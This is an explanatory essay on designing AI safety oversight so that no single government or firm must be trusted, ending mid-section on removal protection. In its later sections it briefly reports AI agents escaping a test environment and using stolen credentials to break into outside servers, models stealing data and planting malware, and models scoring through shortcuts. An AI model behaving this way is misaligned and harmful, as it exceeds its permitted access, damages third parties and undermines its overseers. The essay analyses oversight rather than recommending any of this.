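# Whether AI safety rules can be designed without trusting any single government or firm

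## What does it mean for a safety rule not to depend on trusting one party?

AI safety rules are the laws, licence conditions and company commitments meant to keep AI from causing serious harm. Most of them concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. To train such a model, a developer's computers process an enormous body of text and other data, adjusting the model's internal numbers until its outputs improve. Regulators often measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations in it. California's law on frontier AI sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, a one with 26 zeros. A machine doing a billion billion operations a second would need a little over three years to do that many. The count is only a rough guide to what a model can do, but outsiders can trace the chips, buildings and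 electricity that computing on this scale requires.

The harms in question are what lawmakers call catastrophic risks, meaning mass death, injury or very large damage, and each law sets its own numerical thresholds. A model might help someone build a biological or chemical weapon or break into the computers that run a power grid, or it might escape its developers' control.

Somebody has to write AI safety rules and check whether developers follow them. If a single company or government does both, the public relies on that party's honesty and skill, with no way of noticing if either fails.

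### A developer and a ministry agree

On 26 June 2026, OpenAI announced a model named GPT-5.6 Sol and said that, at the Trump administration's request, only customers the administration had approved could use it. OpenAI did not name the customers, but there were roughly 20, according to O'Brien (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*. In *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol*, OpenAI wrote that the model stayed below the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in its Preparedness Framework, where it sets its own risk thresholds. In OpenAI's tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working exploit by itself.

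Two weeks later the government cleared the model for general release. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* (Stan, 2026) describes a review run through the Commerce Department's AI testing centre (now called CAISSI) and involving the commerce secretary, the treasury secretary and the national cyber director. OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company made "many changes" along the way.

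A developer said its model was safe enough, and a ministry agreed. Both may well have been right, but what would an outsider need in order to believe it?

Brundage's *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, an essay from before the 2024 US election, gives a demanding answer. Outsiders should have high confidence that the developer will not cause a catastrophe by accident, enable others to cause one, or guard its technology so loosely that a thief could cause one. They should be able to rely on its statements about testing, safeguards, and how people use the technology being complete and accurate. They should also know that it has no plan to do deliberate harm, and that signs would be visible well in advance if that were to change.

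OpenAI's announcement is relevant to the first of these points only if the reader already accepts the second. An outsider could not inspect the government's reasoning either. The administration finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had still not published it on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). By then federal agencies faced a lawsuit (Hale, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, 2026) and criticism for revealing so little about how they test. It is also unclear how independent the ministry's agreement was, because officials may have relied on what OpenAI's staff told them.

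Governments can also err in the other direction. Earlier that June, a government directive had led Anthropic, OpenAI's chief rival, to take two models offline. O'Brien recounts that Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford, told reporters that almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry saw a factual basis for the directive. Outsiders had no good way to tell who was right.

### Trust assumptions and the five functions

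A trust assumption is something that a particular party must do honestly and competently for a rule to work, when no one else could detect or correct a failure. A shop depends on its cashiers' honesty, but if the owner also counts the till against the receipts, that honesty is not a trust assumption, because the owner could detect missing money.

The trust assumptions in a safety rule are easier to find when the work is split into five functions: writing the rule, measuring compliance, judging the result, stopping a model, and reviewing those decisions. In the GPT-5.6 case, OpenAI wrote its own thresholds, measured the model against them and judged the outcome. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the technical report that came with the release, the company rated Sol "High" for both cybersecurity and biological and chemical risk, one level below Critical, and concluded that its own safeguards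 were sufficient. The government also did some measuring and judging, and in practice it could stop the model, although the executive order behind the process described participation as voluntary. Review is the hardest function to find. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, complained that appointees were deciding company by company who got access, with no law, process or oversight.

Measuring what a model can do is a separate job from judging what should count as success. METR, a non-profit evaluator, estimates how long a task a model can complete, in hours of skilled human work. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that METR's figure for Sol was 11.3 hours if it counted the model's shortcuts as failures, and more than 270 if it counted them as successes. The first figure puts Sol about level with an earlier Anthropic model, while the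 second puts it far beyond any previous model. Choosing between them requires a judgement about what the test is for, which more careful measurement could not settle.

It matters whether the same party both measures a model's safety and judges the result. Suppose a rule requires a model to refuse at least 99% of requests for help with making a pathogen. The developer tries 1,000 requests and the model refuses 960, or 96%, so it fails. A manager reviews the 40 bad answers and decides that 35 of the requests were unrealistic. Without them, the model has refused 960 out of 965, or 99.5%, and the developer reports a pass. The manager may sincerely believe that those requests were unrealistic, but because the developer both measured and judged, nobody outside learns that there were 1,000 requests. A separate judge with the full record would have seen that 35 were excluded and asked why. Splitting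 the job would have achieved nothing if that judge had received only a one-page summary. The same problem can arise when a ministry reviews its own decisions to stop a model or let one through.

### Lack of skill, conflicting interests, coercion

Parties fail at these functions for different reasons, and the remedies do not carry over well from one to another.

Some testers lack the necessary skill. At a February 2026 panel transcribed in Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance* (2026), Stephen Clare, a lead writer of the International AI Safety Report, described an "evaluation gap": the available tests are narrow, go out of date quickly, and often consist of fixed lists of questions quite unlike real use. Clare also said that at the start of 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, needed only minutes to find a universal jailbreak,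 a trick that gets past a model's safeguards on almost any topic, but that the latest models took it seven to ten hours. A weaker team with one afternoon might have found nothing and honestly reported that the safeguards held. Money, expert staff and a second team with different methods help with this problem, but giving the same poor test to a more independent body does not.

Other parties have the skill but benefit from the wrong answer. Brundage gives the example of Volkswagen's engineers, who understood emissions testing well enough to build cars that ran clean only during the test. The problem is subtler with public regulators. The classic account, economist George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), argued that as a rule an industry acquires its own regulation and has the state run it mainly for the industry's benefit. Firms want to use the state's power to coerce,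 which they lack. Stigler reasoned that they usually prefer a barrier against new rivals to a cash subsidy, because a subsidy would attract newcomers who would take a share. The US Civil Aeronautics Board, for example, had not allowed in a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. Texas and Louisiana set a load limit of 7,000 pounds for trucks that competed with the railways by serving two or more stations, but allowed 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one.

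Stigler argued that voters tolerate regulation that serves an industry because each of them loses only a little, and learning about it would take more effort than the knowledge is worth. The industry gains a lot and can offer politicians votes and resources. He therefore thought it useless to preach to regulators, and that reformers would have to change a commission's political support and reward its members for something other than their services to the industry.

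This is usually called regulatory capture, in which an oversight body comes to serve the industry it supervises, or some firms within it. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler's article never used the phrase. He also overstated his case. An anniversary essay in ProMarket lists his most famous sentence first among the article's weaknesses, and Stigler himself conceded that his statistics on occupational licensing were not robust, with over half the coefficients insignificant. The economist Sam Peltzman's milder reading, summarised in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), is probably the better guide for AI. Drug-safety rules and the US banking reforms of 2010 may do good on balance, but large firms bear the cost of complying far more easily than small ones, and many smaller banks left the market.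 A costly testing rule for AI could protect both the public and the biggest developers, so a big developer's request for regulation is weak evidence for or against capture.

Coercion occurs when a party knows the right answer and has no private reason to hide it, but someone else can punish it for speaking. For example, a minister may be able to dismiss a director at will. Critics already worry about this at CAISI, whose officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). The remedy is to remove the threat, for instance by protecting officials from dismissal by law or guaranteeing funding whatever they find. In practice the categories overlap. A government that wants to keep an inspector quiet can cut the budget until the inspector can't do the job properly, which looks from outside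 like a lack of skill.

### Who guards the guardians

Adding a second party to watch the first raises the old question of who watches the second. The Roman satirist Juvenal asked it about the guards husbands set over their wives. Hurwicz (2007) took it up in his Nobel lecture in economics, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* If every guard needs another guard, the chain never ends, and Hurwicz noted that "an infinity of guardians is not usually available". But he thought there were several ways out, and two of them correspond to the two main strategies for AI rules.

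One way to avoid depending on a single party is to remove the need for trust. Hurwicz's example is a device in a parking lot that slashes the tyres of anyone leaving by the wrong exit, so no attendant has to be honest. The nearest equivalent for safety rules is evidence that anyone can check. US regulators crash cars into walls and share the data with the public, so a sceptical engineer can check the rating. This approach has limits for AI. As Brundage notes, the information that would show a system to be harmless may compromise security, privacy or intellectual property, and a full record of how a model answers questions about pathogens could itself be dangerous. Someone also has to design the rule, just as someone has to decide where to put the device in the parking lot.

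The other way is to spread trust, so that the rule fails only if several parties fail together. Hurwicz imagines three guards. The first watches the treasure, the second watches the first, and the third watches the second. The first also watches the third, so no more guards are needed. He adds that this works only if being watched makes the guards behave truthfully. The scheme fails if the three guards agree to split the treasure, just as AI inspection would fail if three inspectors all used the same faulty test or all answered to the same minister.

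A guard needs a reason to watch. James Madison addressed this in *Federalist 51* (1788), one of the essays urging Americans to adopt their constitution. He wrote that the best security against power collecting in one place is to give those who run each department both the "constitutional means" and the "personal motives" to resist the others: "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." Hurwicz gives a modern example. Members of an agency took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors, who did the same with theirs. Higher judicial officials broke the ring with a sting operation, which also advanced their careers.

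A party can have a motive to check an AI developer but lack the means. A rival developer has a strong motive to expose a competitor's bad safety test but no right to see it. The UK institute has skilled testers, but Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (September 2026) described reports that it would not get access to the two companies' new models. An outside checker adds rather little if it needs the developer's permission to look.

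### The case for trusting somebody

Some trust is still reasonable, because checking takes money and time. Stigler cites a finding that natural gas sold across US state lines cost 5 to 6 percent more than gas sold within a state because of the administrative costs of federal reviews, including delay. OpenAI similarly objected that the vetting of GPT-5.6 kept the best tools from users and cyber defenders, and said it should not become "the long-term default". The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but the burden is real. Secrecy has drawbacks too, but it can also be justified. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) found that many details of the federal process were confidential, and some of them may have been useful to an attacker.

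Elected governments also have a claim to trust that companies lack. In Hurwicz's lecture, voters are the top-level guardians. They can vote out elected supervisors whose inspectors are corrupt, which gives the supervisors a reason to keep the inspectors honest, but they can't vote out OpenAI's management. Some of the questions are also not technical. Hiroki Hibuka, a Japanese law professor on the panel that Digital Watch recorded, said that how many deaths a society will tolerate from self-driving cars is a matter for democratic debate. The same surely goes for the 99% refusal rate in the invented rule about pathogens. A laboratory can measure that rate, but it has no special standing to decide that one dangerous answer in a hundred is acceptable.

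The electoral check has gaps, though. Voters can punish only failures they learn about, and Stigler's point about the difficulty of getting information applies fully to them when test results are secret. An election held after a catastrophe can't protect its victims. People in other countries use American models but can't vote in American elections. Elected governments therefore have a strong claim to write the rules and decide how much risk is acceptable, but a much weaker claim to be the only party that checks whether developers follow the rules.

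## Can AI firms be held to their own safety promises?

The leading developers published safety rules for themselves well before any law on frontier AI took effect. Anthropic released the first such framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, followed within a year. In broad terms, each company describes an ability that would make a model dangerous, tests its models for that ability, and promises stronger safeguards or a halt once a model has it.

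The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, shows how many of the five functions stay inside the company. Anthropic sets the danger levels. One is a model that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a chemical or biological weapon. Another is for models that automate AI research, which Anthropic will treat as reached if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation plausibly explains much of the doubling.

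A lot depends on how the company interprets a definition like this. Other sources of progress might decline, so that the field keeps its old pace only because AI tools do a growing share of the research. Anthropic decided in July that this would not meet the threshold, because progress would not be speeding up. That interpretation is defensible, since Anthropic wants the threshold to catch a runaway process, but Anthropic chose it and is also the company that would have to act if the threshold were met.

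Anthropic also judges the results. Its experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report every three to six months. The chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with development or release. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders with no financial stake in the company, learn of the decision afterwards. Both must approve a report only if it relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk other companies' models already pose. Outside review is compulsory if the Trust requests it, or if a model reaches the automated-research threshold and the published report omits so much that readers could not judge it. In the second case, the reviewers have 30 days to comment and may finish after the company has acted.

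In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its safety policy and reported several lapses (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. The company judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, and it extended the interval to six months in the next version of the policy. The delay was minor, and rushing makes tests worse. But the company itself set the deadline, decided that missing it was harmless and then extended it, and the public knows this only because the company disclosed it.

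On 10 February 2026, Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the automated-research threshold. It conceded that ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

### Promises that depend on rivals

Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its best-known promise. The old version, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, required the company to stop training a model that reached a certain threshold unless it could be sure the model would be safe. An executive told *Time* that it made no sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

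Anthropic explains this reasoning more fully in the policy. If one careful developer pauses while the others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research, which could leave the world less safe. Anthropic withdrew the pledge in anticipation of this situation, which it said had not yet arisen.

The public may have lost less than it seems. Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if rivals did not adopt similar ones, according to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the rewrite posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, researchers at GovAI, a centre for the study of AI governance, thought it better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that the company would not follow in practice. But they feared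 that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and noted that the new reports still rely largely on self-reporting.

Anthropic still makes two promises to delay, and both depend on what its rivals do. If it has a model past the automated-research threshold and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise covers a close race in which one of several rivals is careless. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but that commits it to very little.

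The other two companies have similar escape clauses. In its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI allowed itself to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised first to confirm that the risk had changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and to keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. Google DeepMind's clause, in its February 2025 framework, was looser. The company wrote that whether it followed its own protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

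None of the three companies needs an outsider's consent to change its safety framework. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. At OpenAI, a staff group makes recommendations and the company's leadership decides, with oversight from a board committee. Google DeepMind also revises its own framework. Provisions that let a company relax its rules when rivals are careless make economic sense for each company, but together they are worrying. Each company judges for itself how careful its rivals are, usually from outside and with poor information, and a single careless release could give all the others a reason to loosen their rules.

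### Pledges to the White House

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen AI companies also signed up to eight voluntary commitments at the request of the Biden White House. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored each company's publicly disclosed behaviour against a detailed rubric. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was only a little over half. Companies did worst on securing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. The average score there was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies got zero.

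These scores measure disclosure as much as conduct. A firm with excellent but secret security would get the same zero as a firm with none. This is a limitation of the method, but the public, like the researchers, has only what the companies publish.

The Trump administration obtained its own pledges on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI. Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they hack into systems they weren't meant to access. A second internal team checks that those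 controls work, and an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses them again. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

On paper, this is an improvement on a company that checks itself once, but the final check still rests with the company's own board. The accord creates no new legal requirements, and President Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while the White House adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility". ABC News reported that, as of 8 November, the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies' compliance.

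Courts might enforce a safety pledge that a government does not. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that voluntary standards already carry some legal force in the United States through the law of negligence, under which people can sue a company that failed to take reasonable care. It cites a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Most tugboats had none, but the court still found a breach of duty, because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved. By the same reasoning, an AI developer that skipped a well-known precaution could not defend itself by saying that its rivals had skipped it too.

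This gives companies a reason to keep their promises, and possibly also a reason to make vaguer ones. Its main weakness is that a court can act only after somebody has been harmed, and Kierans and colleagues accept that the worst harms could exceed any industry's ability to compensate the victims.

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. A company can therefore be held to its own framework, but it writes that framework itself and may change it if it publishes the new version with its reasons. The enforceable framework may also differ from the company's best-known safety policy. Anthropic states in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that it deals with SB 53's definitions of catastrophic risk in "separate compliance frameworks".

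### Who can overrule the chief executive?

All of these arrangements rely at some point on a board. Whether that helps depends on who appoints the directors and what happens when they use their power.

A non-profit controlled OpenAI, and its directors owed their duty to the organisation's mission, not to investors. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with the board. They had the legal right to do so, but more than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, offered them jobs. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board. A law firm that later reviewed the affair for the new board found that the old directors had acted within their authority, that Altman's conduct had not required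 his removal, and that the dispute did not arise from concerns about product safety.

The crisis therefore shows only that a board can have the formal power to dismiss a chief executive and still lose, because the staff and the investor can take the company's value elsewhere. Investors had not defeated a safety decision, but a board that wanted to stop a lucrative model would face the same threat.

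Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit business are now both public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose. Under the law of Delaware, where both are incorporated, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce that duty, so the general public cannot. OpenAI's non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, can appoint and remove the business's directors, but at first most of the same people sat on both boards.

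Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust separates the two groups more clearly. Its trustees can elect a majority of Anthropic's board. Since April 2026 they have also been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs their approval for its choice of reviewers. These powers are useful, but the trustees cannot block an ordinary decision to release a model, and Anthropic has to consult them on changes to the policy but does not need their consent. A large enough supermajority of shareholders can also alter the Trust's powers without the trustees' agreement. The Trust has not yet had a public test like the one OpenAI's board failed in 2023.

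### Employees as a check

Employees often know about a problem before any director does. Anthropic makes some use of this knowledge. It shares unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 staff, accepts anonymous complaints that it has broken its policy, and promises not to use non-disparagement clauses to stop people from raising safety concerns publicly. But employees' warnings help only if executives listen. On the day of the White House accord, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

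The most serious of those hacks became public in July 2026. A swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in the non-profit evaluator METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. On 1 October *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

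OpenAI said an investigation found that the three researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company said that the firings were not about safety concerns or speaking out, and that its work required a high degree of trust. It did not specify what the researchers had done.

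The researchers give a different account. Korbak wrote that he was told he was fired for the way he had communicated with METR, and that "talking to METR" was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI systems, and according to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired the three researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. In the letter, which Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) dates to 8 October, the three warned that the way OpenAI had talked about the firings had made former colleagues "afraid to speak".

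Both accounts could be partly right. OpenAI may have a real confidentiality rule, and conscientious people may have broken it while doing what they thought was their job. Outsiders can't settle the matter without the messages and the exact wording of the rule, which OpenAI has not published. Either way, employees are now a weaker check on the company, because the next researcher who has to explain an incident to an outside evaluator knows that a misjudged message can end a career but doesn't know exactly what the rule allows.

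California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53. But it covers only employees whose work is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, which leaves out contractors and most engineers. It also protects only reports to the attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the power to act, and not reports to journalists or private evaluators such as METR. California's older, more general whistleblower law covers all employees, but it protects reports of suspected lawbreaking, so it may not cover a report about a model that is dangerous but legal.

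That last gap is wider at the federal level. US securities law, for example, protects people who report fraud against investors. That would help an employee whose company had lied to shareholders about safety, but not one whose company had taken a terrible risk without lying about it. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill in 2025 to protect AI whistleblowers. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, still lists whistleblower protection among the issues it wants Congress to legislate on.

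European Union law is the broadest of the three. Its whistleblower directive covers contractors and job applicants as well as employees, and the EU's AI Act extends it to people who report violations of that act. The directive also protects people who go to the press, if the authorities have failed to respond or the danger is imminent. But it too covers only breaches of the law, and how much it would help someone whose employer and contract are in San Francisco is unclear.

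### The case for self-regulation

Despite these gaps, self-regulation has advantages that a government would find hard to match, including speed. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, correcting definitions within weeks when readers found them unclear. No legislature works that fast, but a company can also loosen a rule in an afternoon.

Developers also have most of the expertise in frontier safety, as Freedman and Hadfield (2026) concede in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, even though they campaign for licensed outside inspectors. Anthropic, for example, set itself the goal of finding ways around its own biological and chemical weapons safeguards at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it rewards for doing so. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* report that it reached this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three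 months early, by building an automated system and comparing its findings with the outsiders'. Few public agencies could have built such a system, but Anthropic itself ran the comparison and declared the goal met.

Reputation may influence AI firms more than sceptics allow. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes a "Race to the Top". When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few recruits have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Amodei has an obvious interest in this story and offers no figures, but the mechanism is plausible because talented researchers are scarce and can choose where to work. It should work best for practices that recruits can see from outside the firm.

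The disclosures of 2026 are probably the best evidence for self-regulation. After OpenAI revealed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic searched its own records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier, stealing data from one and planting malware in another. It published this, though it could probably have kept quiet. But Freedman and Hadfield point out that nobody noticed the intrusions when they happened, and that no independent institution would have discovered them if Anthropic had said nothing. The public has no way of estimating how many failures companies have not disclosed.

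Companies have also slowed down to their own disadvantage. In November 2026 Anthropic put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (Slashdot, 2026). It also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). These were serious steps for a company preparing to sell shares to the public. But Anthropic chose the length of the delay and will decide for itself whether the security work is good enough. Amodei does not think voluntary restraint will be enough either, and he called for legislation in the essay where he announced the delay.

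## How does political pressure reach an oversight body, and can law block it?

Legislation needs a public body to carry it out, and politicians control most of what such a body depends on. They can replace its head, cut its budget, change whom it reports to, decide what it may publish, or redefine its duties. They don't have to order a false test result, because a director who has watched a predecessor lose the job can usually work out which findings would be unwelcome.

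CAISSI, the US government's AI testing centre, is exposed to political pressure through all five channels. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement standards agency. It became CAISI in June 2025 and had become CAISSI by November 2026. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* credits it with some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, but neither AI developers nor the rest of the government has any legal duty to listen to it.

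### Two directors in three months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead the centre, but he lasted four days. According to the trade publication MeriTalk, *The Washington Post* reported that the White House had him removed after realising that he had worked for Anthropic. The administration was then in a dispute with Anthropic over the company's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful purpose". The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) reported that Burns was still going through onboarding when the department picked someone else, and that an official said only that it had decided to move in a different direction.

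There are good reasons to keep a recent employee of one developer from running the body that tests them all. But a conflict-of-interest rule would have existed before the appointment and would also have covered people from Google or xAI, and the department cited no such rule. Whatever the motive, the next director had reason to think that the White House could end the job within a week.

That director was Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. He resigned on 20 July, after three months. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the appointment had always been temporary. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, suggested in a letter to the commerce secretary that the White House had ousted both men, but the public evidence is much thinner for Fall. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head.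 The department expected to name a permanent successor within weeks, but ABC News found the post still vacant in November.

### What the centre may publish

On 9 June *The Wall Street Journal* reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out a new executive order. According to the summary in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the article named the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, among the officials responsible. Officials gave the instruction as they grew more worried that people would misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The centre could still test models and work with other agencies.

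This worry justifies keeping the details of an attack secret. Even a bare "fail" might point attackers towards a vulnerable model, so it can also be sensible to delay publishing a result while the developer repairs the model. An open-ended pause that covers good results as well as bad is harder to defend. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked the White House to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible". According to *CAISI Letter* (Budd, 2026), the June order also lets the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence service, decide when to share the results of a new classified testing process with developers and researchers.

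The centre kept publishing some research after the reported halt, so ABC News was too broad when it wrote in November that publication had stopped. A month after the halt, the centre released CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a 21-page report on a Chinese model. Later in July it published a preliminary assessment, made jointly with the UK's institute, of the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, another Chinese model (CAISI, 2026). NIST's publications page also lists new guidance on handling incidents and on measuring how much AI helps people do dangerous things, but no assessment of an American model since the halt. The only pre-release test of an American model on that page dates from when the centre was called the AI Safety Institute, so the June instruction may have confirmed an existing practice of not publishing such tests.

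As a result, Americans can read their government's findings on Chinese models but not on the American ones they are far more likely to use. Each report may be accurate, but the collection can still mislead. Withholding findings has not always served the administration's stated aims, though. Khanna complained that the centre had also stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, which the administration had asked it to study in the AI Action Plan.

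Outsiders could also no longer see the terms of the centre's access. In May the centre announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the centre had also renegotiated its older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the commerce secretary's directives. According to Transformer, the Commerce Department that month removed the section of its website describing the three new agreements and did not explain why.

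### Money, mandate and the White House

ABC News puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Transformer counts about $15 million for 2026, because it includes half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, and says the British institute has almost six times as much. Both ratios imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million. IFP estimates that the American centre would need at least $84 million a year to carry out its AI Action Plan tasks for preparing the country for advanced AI.

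The centre has always been small, and there is no sign that anyone cut its budget to punish a finding. But a small team has to leave some models untested, probably relies more on what developers tell it, and has little to fall back on if a minister withdraws support. Congress provides the basic $10 million and can decline to renew it in any year.

Its mandate is just as easy to change. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, gave the centre a new name and purpose in a press release, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, which promised a "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science" body. He needed no vote because Congress had never written the centre's duties into law. NIST's current description, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, makes the centre the industry's main point of contact in government and tasks it with guarding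 against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

These jobs can conflict. Suppose the centre's testers find that a popular American model will help almost anyone break into a hospital's computers. Publishing the finding would serve the public, but it would also give European regulators a reason to restrict the model, and the centre is also supposed to help prevent such restrictions. A director could, in good faith, decide to publish the finding or to withhold it.

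A government can also leave a body's mandate alone and give its work to someone else. The June order put the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in charge of classified tests of models' cyber abilities. Some officials told the *Journal* that this gave a new group work the centre was already doing. CISA is also poorly equipped for the job. According to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, the administration has cut CISA's staff by a third, forced out nearly all its senior career officials and never had a Senate-confirmed head there.

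The last development was a request for the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials who spoke anonymously. They described the request as recent in an Associated Press story that ABC News carried in November. Informal reporting is hard for outsiders to assess because it need not leave any record of what the office asked for or what the centre changed.

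ABC News reports that some people think being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The events of June give that argument some force, because a testing body's independence is of little use if nobody in power consults it. The centre seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the government forced it offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do, but according to Transformer the centre's evaluations had little influence on the decision. The people with influence were the treasury secretary, the chief of staff and others the president listens to. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) describes a similar group.

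But this kind of influence depends on particular people staying in their jobs. The chief of staff, Susie Wiles, coordinated AI policy across the government for eight months, and her departure helped leave what The Information's *White House Moves to Fill 'Void' on AI and Cyber Policy* calls a void. The White House dismissed Cairncross in November, according to *White House fires cyber director in wake of outages, sources say* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

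### Trump v. Slaughter

The United States traditionally guarded against this kind of pressure with removal protection, a legal rule that an official may be dismissed only for stated causes such as neglect of duty. The centre's directors never had this protection, and on 29 June 2026 Congress lost much of its power to grant it.

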